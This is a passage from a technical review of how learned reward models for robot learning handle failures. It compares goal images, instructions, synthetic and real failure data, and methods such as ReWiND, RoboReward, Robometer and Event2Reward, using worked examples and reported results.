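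In a small test of opposite verbs, Ma and colleagues used LIV to score untrimmed robot videos in which the robot opened something, such as a fridge, and then closed it. They used the last frame as the goal image and the earlier action as the instruction. The image and language scores moved in opposite directions, as they should. This shows that LIV responded to more than the presence of a fridge, although "open the fridge" might score well because the shelves and food come into view. Ma and colleagues also show robot videos in which LIV's language score failed to follow progress.

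Other results are less encouraging. Huang, Liu and colleagues found that scores from CLIP and a related network stayed high when they negated the instruction. A builder can check a reward for this with two images and two instructions:

V = [S(open, "open") − S(shut, "open")] − [S(open, "close") − S(shut, "close")]

The first word in each pair of brackets is the state of the door, and the second is the verb in the instruction. If opening the door raises the score by 0.02 under both instructions, V is zero and the verb has no effect. V should be clearly positive. The arm should stay parked in both images, because otherwise V may measure which arm pose goes with which verb.

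### What to use as the goal

A goal image specifies everything it shows, including details that don't matter. If the arm is visible, the image doesn't indicate whether the arm's pose is part of the task. Taking the picture with the arm parked avoids rewarding the working pose, but it can discourage the robot from reaching at all.

The invented cloth-folding model from earlier shows both effects. The arm's parked and working poses are 0.9 apart, and the cloth's flat and folded states are 0.3 apart. The table gives the change in score since the start, when the arm is parked and the cloth is flat. The last two rows use two goal images of the folded cloth, one with each arm pose.

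| Goal | Arm at working pose, cloth flat | Arm halfway, cloth flat | Cloth folded, arm parked | Cloth folded, arm at working pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm at working pose | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Arm parked | −0.65 | −0.24 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Two images, nearest counts | 0 | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two images, average embedding | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When the goal image shows the arm parked, hovering no longer gives a positive total reward; only folding the cloth does. But the robot loses 0.65 on the way to the cloth and recovers most of it only when it withdraws. Suppose it takes 10 steps to reach the cloth, 5 to grasp, 15 to fold and 10 to withdraw. With γ = 0.98, the discounted total for the whole attempt is about −0.11, compared with 0 for never moving. One way to avoid this is to give the reward only once, after the arm has withdrawn.

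VIP's reward can use a set of goal images. Averaging their embeddings creates a new false peak in the reward, with the arm halfway between the two poses and the cloth still flat. Using the nearest goal image avoids that peak but still penalises arm positions missing from the set, so it helps to photograph the finished task with the arm in many poses.

Anything all the pictures share remains part of the goal, so the builder should vary everything except the task state. For example, if every picture has the same lighting, the reward can still follow the lighting. These conclusions come from the model, and a builder should confirm them by running the arm test with each type of goal.

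An instruction doesn't specify the arm, the lighting or the background, which is one reason Alakuijala and colleagues prefer it to a goal image. But it also leaves open how far a microwave door should swing and which of two microwaves the user means. The builder also has to rely on the network to connect words with images. LIV's scores on robot videos were less smooth with instructions than with goal images, though fine-tuning on video from the same setting reduced the difference. More precise wording, such as "open the microwave door all the way", helps only if the reward can distinguish a half-open door from a fully open one.

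## Adding failures to the training data

Better goals and contrast examples can't supply the failures that success-only video lacks. The obvious remedy is to add some.

In the three-frame example, the frame with the hand at the handle and the door shut (h = 1, c = 0) had the label 0.5. Suppose the builder adds one missed grasp, in which the same-looking frame has the label 0. The reward ah + bc must give both frames the same score, so least squares minimises

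(a − 0.5)² + a² + (a + b − 1)²

The answer is a = 0.25 and b = 0.75. Adding the failure helps, because the door now counts three times as much as the hand, and a robot that stays at the handle after a miss gets a reward of 0.25 instead of 0.5. But a robot with a firm grip on the handle also gets only 0.25. If the training data has three misses for every success, both robots get 0.125.

More failures can't fix this, because the reward's inputs are the same in both cases. Finer visual detail would help, such as a feature g that is 1 when the fingers are around the handle and 0 otherwise. Then 0.5g + 0.5c fits every frame exactly, giving 0 to the miss and 0.5 to the grip. Earlier frames would also help, since they may show the gripper closing and pulling while the door stays still. Before the gripper closes, the two attempts are the same, and 0.25 is a fair score for both.

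The kinds of failure example in use differ in what they teach about this frame.

| Training example | Label for the hand at the handle, door shut |
|---|---|
| Ordinary success | 0.5 |
| Success that runs backwards from this point | 0.5, then falling as the hand withdraws |
| Success that stops at this point | A low grade, such as 2 out of 5 |
| Success with the instruction "open the fridge" | 0, or 1 out of 5 |
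| Real miss, compared with a success | No number, only that the whole attempt is worse |
| Real miss, with the moment marked | No number, but no higher than before the miss |

### Failures made from successes

ReWiND, the robot-trained reward of Zhang and colleagues, learns from successes that turn round partway. Training picks a random frame i, plays the video up to it, then plays k frames in reverse:

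o₁, …, o_i, o_{i−1}, …, o_{i−k}

If a 10-frame video plays forward to frame 6 and then backward for three frames, the labels rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. When the reversal comes just after the robot lifts a cup, the video looks like the robot picked up the cup and then lost it.

Reversing a video of a success leaves each frame's label unchanged, so a progress predictor that takes one image at a time learns nothing new. A reward model that also takes earlier frames learns that progress can fall, which stops it from simply counting frames. Reversed videos of door opening also show hands retreating from shut doors, but they never show an arm going through the whole pulling motion while the door stays shut, because the door moves whenever the hand pulls.

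Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some reversed videos are physically impossible, but argue that these do no harm because the robot will never produce them. That seems right, but real failures can also look unlike any reversed success. For example, a dropped cup falls at once and may roll away, while a reversed video of a lift shows the gripper lowering the cup gently.

The test used 17 new simulated tasks, with failures, near-successes and successes from policies at different stages of training. The rank correlation between the reward's ordering of attempts and the correct one was 0.82 when the training data included reversed videos and 0.56 when it didn't. It was only 0.18 when the training data included no demonstrations from the test environment, so reversing videos from other environments did not make up for the lack of local data. Marking the position of every frame raised the frame-order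 correlation on new demonstrations from 0.79 to 0.85 but lowered the correlation for ranking attempts from 0.82 to 0.71, which again shows why frame-order correlation is misleading.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates failures in two other ways to train a reward that grades a finished attempt from 1 to 5. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the same video gets partial credit when the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf and none when it is to clean the pot. Language models write these instructions, and a vision-language model rejects any whose grade doesn't fit the video. The second cuts the video short and keeps the instruction.

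Some source videos were successful demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot data. The others were graded attempts, including real failures, from RoboArena, where people test learned policies on real robots. The resulting dataset has 45,072 training examples, 6,232 validation examples and 2,831 test examples, and a person checked every test example.

The most useful ablation removes the synthetic negatives from the training of the smaller model, RoboReward-4B. Errors are in grade points.

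| Training data | Average error, whole test | Average error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No synthetic negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which come from one robot platform, aren't enough to train a reward model that works on other robots and scenes, and that synthetic negatives provide what is missing. The first column supports this, but much of that test consists of demonstrations edited by the same procedure that produced the synthetic negatives, so some of the gain must come from training on examples like those in the test. The synthetic negatives made almost no difference on RoboArena's real attempts. However, all three versions had trained on real RoboArena failures, so the table doesn't show how much synthetic negatives would help someone who has no real failures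 to train on.

Both edits leave the robot's movements successful, so neither shows a slip. With a changed instruction, the robot competently finishes a different task, and when a shortened video ends, it is still on course. Training on changed instructions should at least help the reward detect the wrong object. But when Liang and colleagues trained a real robot with RoboReward to compare it with Robometer, RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object.

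### Full marks for a shut drawer

Lee and colleagues also examined mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model with extra training for robotics. They prompted it for grades instead of training it as a reward. In one attempt to pull out a drawer, the gripper slid off to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave 5 out of 5. In another attempt the drawer opened, and the model gave 2. A third robot was supposed to move a toy monkey onto a towel. The video ended with the monkey hovering above it, and the model again gave 5.

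Lee and colleagues then prompted the model to describe the videos. Its descriptions correctly identified the drawer, the handle and even the can of green beans in the background. But its description of the failed attempt included the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling, while its description of the successful one ended with the gripper ready to grasp. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence. That would explain the false grasp in the first description, but not why the second left out the drawer opening.

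These grades affect how well a robot learns. Before reinforcement learning, a real robot opened the drawer in 10% of trials. Afterwards it succeeded in 90% with a person giving the rewards, 80% with the larger RoboReward-8B and 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. On the monkey task, success rose from 5% to 75%, 50% and 10% respectively with the same three sources of reward. Each figure comes from 20 trials, but the gap between the two learned rewards is large on both tasks. So a reward model trained on mostly synthetic failures can train a robot well, though not as well as a person can.

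### Sorting real failures into kinds

Most rewards trained on failures use robot data. *Adapt2Reward* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from human video instead. It adapts a video-language model using Something-Something V2, a collection of 220,837 short clips of people handling objects, plus 560 simulated robot videos per training task, half of which show failures.

The simplest way to use the failures is to train the reward to output 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Yang and colleagues found that a reward trained this way generalises badly, giving high scores to failed attempts on a task outside the training set. They argue that with so few robot videos, the network learns to recognise the training successes instead of what made the other attempts fail.

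Their alternative sorts each task's failures into three groups by the similarity of their video features. For closing a drawer, the robot mostly wandered without touching the drawer in one group, closed it and opened it again in another, and lined up with it but didn't finish closing it in the third. Each group gets a *failure prompt*, a few learned tokens placed before the instruction. Training raises a failed video's match with the instruction when it follows that group's prompt, and lowers its match with the plain instruction and with the instruction after any other group's prompt. For successful videos, training lowers the match with the instruction after any failure prompt. The reward is how well a video matches the plain instruction.

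This encourages the network to represent how an attempt failed. A planner choosing the robot's actions succeeded more often with this reward than with the plain success-or-failure reward. A mixture of random failures and near-successes worked better than either alone. Adding human clips of six kinds of action to the robot training video also raised the planner's success rate on four new tasks from 30% to 69%. LIV, fine-tuned on the same successful videos, reached 39%.

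The groups are based on visual similarity, so they may not match the causes of failure. Two grasps that miss a cup by a centimetre on different sides might fall into different groups, and a miss might be grouped with late slips that look like successes. All the experiments also took place in simulation, where the software could label each failure automatically.

### Comparing whole attempts

Robometer learns from failed attempts by comparing videos. During training, the network receives two videos and an instruction, and predicts which video shows the task done better. If a robot reaches the handle, slips, tries again and gives up, few people would agree on a progress score for every frame, but nearly everyone would agree that the attempt was worse than a success. For successful demonstrations, the network also learns to predict progress, using elapsed time as the label.

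Each pair contrasts a success with a real failure at the same task, the right task with another task, or a forward video with a partly reversed one. Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the network can't use length to tell them apart.

Liang and colleagues add these ingredients in turn in their ablations. In the first test, they trained on 1,709 successful simulated demonstrations, adding 1,929 failures for the last row, and evaluated on new simulated tasks. In the second, they trained on Robometer's full collection of over a million trajectories, with and without the failures, and evaluated on 976 attempts from three institutions that were not in the training data. Kendall's τ here compares the final scores of failed, mediocre and successful attempts.

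| Training | Simulation: τ | Simulation: frame order | New real scenes: τ | New real scenes: frame order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Plus comparisons, no real failures | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Plus real failures | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

On the new scenes, ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the right order rises from about 66% to 77% after adding comparisons that use reversed videos and videos of different tasks, then to 82% after adding real failures. More than two-thirds of the gain therefore requires no real failures, which makes these comparisons a good first step for someone who has only successes. Frame-order correlation barely changes on the new scenes, so it does not reflect this improvement. In simulation, where the failures came from closely related tasks, adding real failures made the larger difference.

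A comparison covers a whole attempt, so it doesn't show when the attempt went wrong. Real failures also don't train the progress score directly. They change it only because it shares most of its network with the comparison. This may be why Robometer can rank finished attempts fairly well and still miss most setbacks, and why it barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one in Luo and colleagues' test.

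### Marking drops and recoveries

*Event2Reward* adds the missing timing by labelling when progress stalls, falls or recovers. Its training set draws on about 100,000 recordings of real robots. A person and GPT-5.6 Sol label each recording separately, and a third party settles disagreements. On 8,146 RoboArena attempts, the human and model labels matched on the main type of event 87.6% of the time.

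Nobody has to decide that a dropped cup is worth 0.3. The marks only say that the score during the drop should be lower than before it and lower than after the robot picks the cup up again. The penalty for a frame with score p is

max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

where m is a small margin. With scores of 0.6 before the drop and 0.7 after the recovery, and m = 0.1, a dropped cup that scores 0.65 costs 0.15², or 0.0225. The penalty disappears once its score falls to 0.5.

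Under these rules, a missed grasp counts as a setback only if the robot already had hold of the object. If the gripper closes beside the microwave handle and the attempt goes no further, training penalises any later rise in the score but lets the robot keep the score it earned for reaching the handle. That is reasonable while the gripper is still at the handle, ready to try again, but too generous if the arm then pulls away empty.

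To test marks against whole-attempt comparisons, the researchers trained rewards from the same starting point, with the same extra recordings, and used each to train policies on four simulated tasks. Success averaged over the course of training was 19.6% with time labels alone, 19.4% with comparisons added and 36.7% with marks added. Comparisons did not raise success here, although they had sharply improved Robometer's ranking of attempts. The likely reason is that the robot's reward was the change in score from moment to moment, and a comparison barely constrains those changes. However, Liang and colleagues found that comparisons and failures sped up learning on two other simulated tasks, so this result may not hold everywhere.

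Training on the marks alone would have failed too. A reward trained only on them after its first stage satisfied 59% of the marked relations, more than any other version, but its scores varied by just 0.002 within an attempt, which is too little to guide a robot. Time labels kept the scores spread out, with a range of 0.51, while the marks corrected their direction. The combined version still satisfied only 54% of the relations, compared with 42% for time labels alone, so many real setbacks did not lower the score.

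On real robots, both *Event2Reward* and Robometer adapted to each task using the same five successes and five flawed attempts. After 30 minutes of training, average success on three insertion tasks was 60.0% with *Event2Reward* and 37.8% with Robometer. On three other tasks, the averages were 90.0% and 81.7%. Marking the five flawed attempts took about a minute per task.

A builder may not need the 100,000 recordings. When the researchers skipped that stage but kept about 20 attempts per task for adaptation, success on ten simulated tasks fell only from 72.2% to 70.1%. Both versions started from the same pretraining on about 20,000 hours of robot and human video, so the small set of marks refined an already capable model.

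### Rewards against human judgement

Tian and colleagues make the broadest case for failure data in a position paper at ICML 2026. They took real, human-scored attempts from RoboArena and checked how often ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as people did.

The rewards agreed with people on 72 to 77% of pairs for picking and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and to 52–62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. Tian and colleagues add up the score over every frame, so a slow attempt can beat a quick one by lasting longer. That could account for some disagreements, though it wouldn't obviously explain why agreement is so much lower for tool use than for picking and placing.

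They then added failures to GVL's prompt, without retraining. Written descriptions of common failures barely helped. Adding video of those failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, such as picking and pushing, where a miss is easy to see. Accuracy on pouring and tool use improved only when the prompt included a score for every frame of the failed example, which raised it by about 10%.

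GVL generated those frame scores itself. Tian and colleagues had it score a pair of attempts ten times, kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as a person had, and used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. This produced a full curve of frame scores from a single human preference. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller for a task without recorded failures. The experiment tested only GVL, so the evidence that failures help during training comes from Robometer and the other trained rewards.

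### Other explanations for false credit

General models were presumably trained on plenty of internet footage of accidents and failures, but Tian and colleagues argue that such footage rarely shows a robot or comes with a person's judgement of what was wrong. The shut drawer example is consistent with their view. Gemini Robotics-ER was trained on robot data and still reported a grasp that never happened.

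Another objection is that camera images don't show what matters, such as the force of a grip. Tian and colleagues answer that people judged these attempts correctly without touch sensors. This is a good answer for spilled nuts, which are easy to see, but a weaker one for a grip hidden behind the gripper. Any evaluator who watched the robot in person also saw more than its cameras recorded. Zhang and colleagues blame occlusion and poor viewpoints, along with a lack of two-armed training data, for ReWiND's poor scores on a successful attempt to scrub a plate. In the h and c example, if the images don't show whether the fingers hold the handle, no number of added failures will separate 0.5 from 0.

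Others would leave the training data alone and have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty, because collecting every kind of failure is impossible and producing some of them is dangerous. Critics respond that a false positive is a failure with a high score, so nobody can measure the false-positive rate from successes alone. I find this convincing for near-misses, which look familiar and may get a confident score. But it mainly shows that a builder needs failures for testing. A few dozen, far fewer than training would need, could be enough to set an uncertainty threshold above which the robot asks a person. Uncertainty can also catch scenes that look nothing like the training data.

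The last alternative is to write checkable rules, for example that the door angle must exceed 80 degrees and stay there for two seconds. These rules are easy to inspect and need little data. Tian and colleagues object that such rules have been hard to extend to the variety of the open world, and they expect rules and learned rewards to work together. They are probably right about a robot that must handle any household request, but a laboratory with one microwave can put a switch on the door, which is cheaper and more reliable than anything else in this section. The learned reward can then be used only to guide the robot toward completion, as in *Event2Reward*.

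### The same failures with different rewards

*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether failure data is enough. The model first classifies what the robot is doing as one of 21 basic actions or none of them. This classification determines which parts of a second network estimate the remaining time. Its inputs are three camera views, the robot's joint positions, recent frames and the first frame of the attempt.

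Fine-tuning Robometer on demonstrations of the same ten tasks reduced its average squared error on new demonstrations from 0.093 to 0.043, compared with 0.020 for SARM2. A second score, from −1 to 1, measured how well each reward sorted the outcomes of a robot's attempts to clean a whiteboard. The fine-tuned Robometer scored 0.000 and SARM2 scored 0.667. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adding failure data, because this fine-tuning used only demonstrations.

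For policy training, however, both rewards were also trained on the same set of about 100 labelled attempts by the robot. Each then guided three rounds of practice from the same starting policy.

| Successes | Starting policy | Fine-tuned Robometer | SARM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold flat shorts | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Fold crumpled shorts | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Clean whiteboard | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

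With so few trials, any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction. Robometer's fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, and SARM2 had more camera views and the joint positions, so the results don't show that the action classifier caused the gaps. They suggest that two reward models can learn different amounts from the same failures, depending on their inputs and design.

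Liang and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned on 11,000 robot attempts that included failures and corrections. Fine-tuning Robometer raised τ from 0.44 to 0.80. The same fine-tuning on the general model that Robometer is built on gave a τ of only 0.10.

### What to try first

The easiest step is to check whether a person can tell a few missed grasps from successes through the reward's own camera. If they can't, moving the camera or adding a second one should come before any training. If the task has a physical signal that software can read, such as a door switch, that signal should determine success.

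Editing existing videos takes computer time but no robot time. Reversed videos suit a reward that uses several frames, videos paired with changed instructions suit one that mixes up objects, and shortened videos suit one that scores finished attempts. For a prompted model, including failure videos in the prompt is a better use of effort than describing failures in words, and difficult tasks probably need frame scores as well.

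The next source of training data is the failures that the robot already produces, which many laboratories delete. A success-or-failure label is enough for comparisons, but if someone is watching the videos anyway, a grade from 1 to 5 is more useful. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, learned rewards with five grades trained policies faster than learned yes-or-no rewards, and about as fast as continuous scores. Marking drops and recoveries takes a little longer, but seems worth it whenever the robot is rewarded for changes in score.

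Adding failures to the training data for VIP and LIV also requires changing their losses, which have no way to use failed attempts. Biza and colleagues' goal-contrastive training, which includes the robot's own failures, is one way to do this. If the difference between success and failure lies in what happened earlier, the builder needs a reward that takes history into account.

Replacing the reward takes the most work, whether the replacement is a stage-aware model like SARM2, an object-motion reward or, in simulation, re-rendered scoring. The builder should first test the current reward on failures it was not trained on, including some from a task absent from its training data. Yang and colleagues' plain success-or-failure reward went wrong on such a task.
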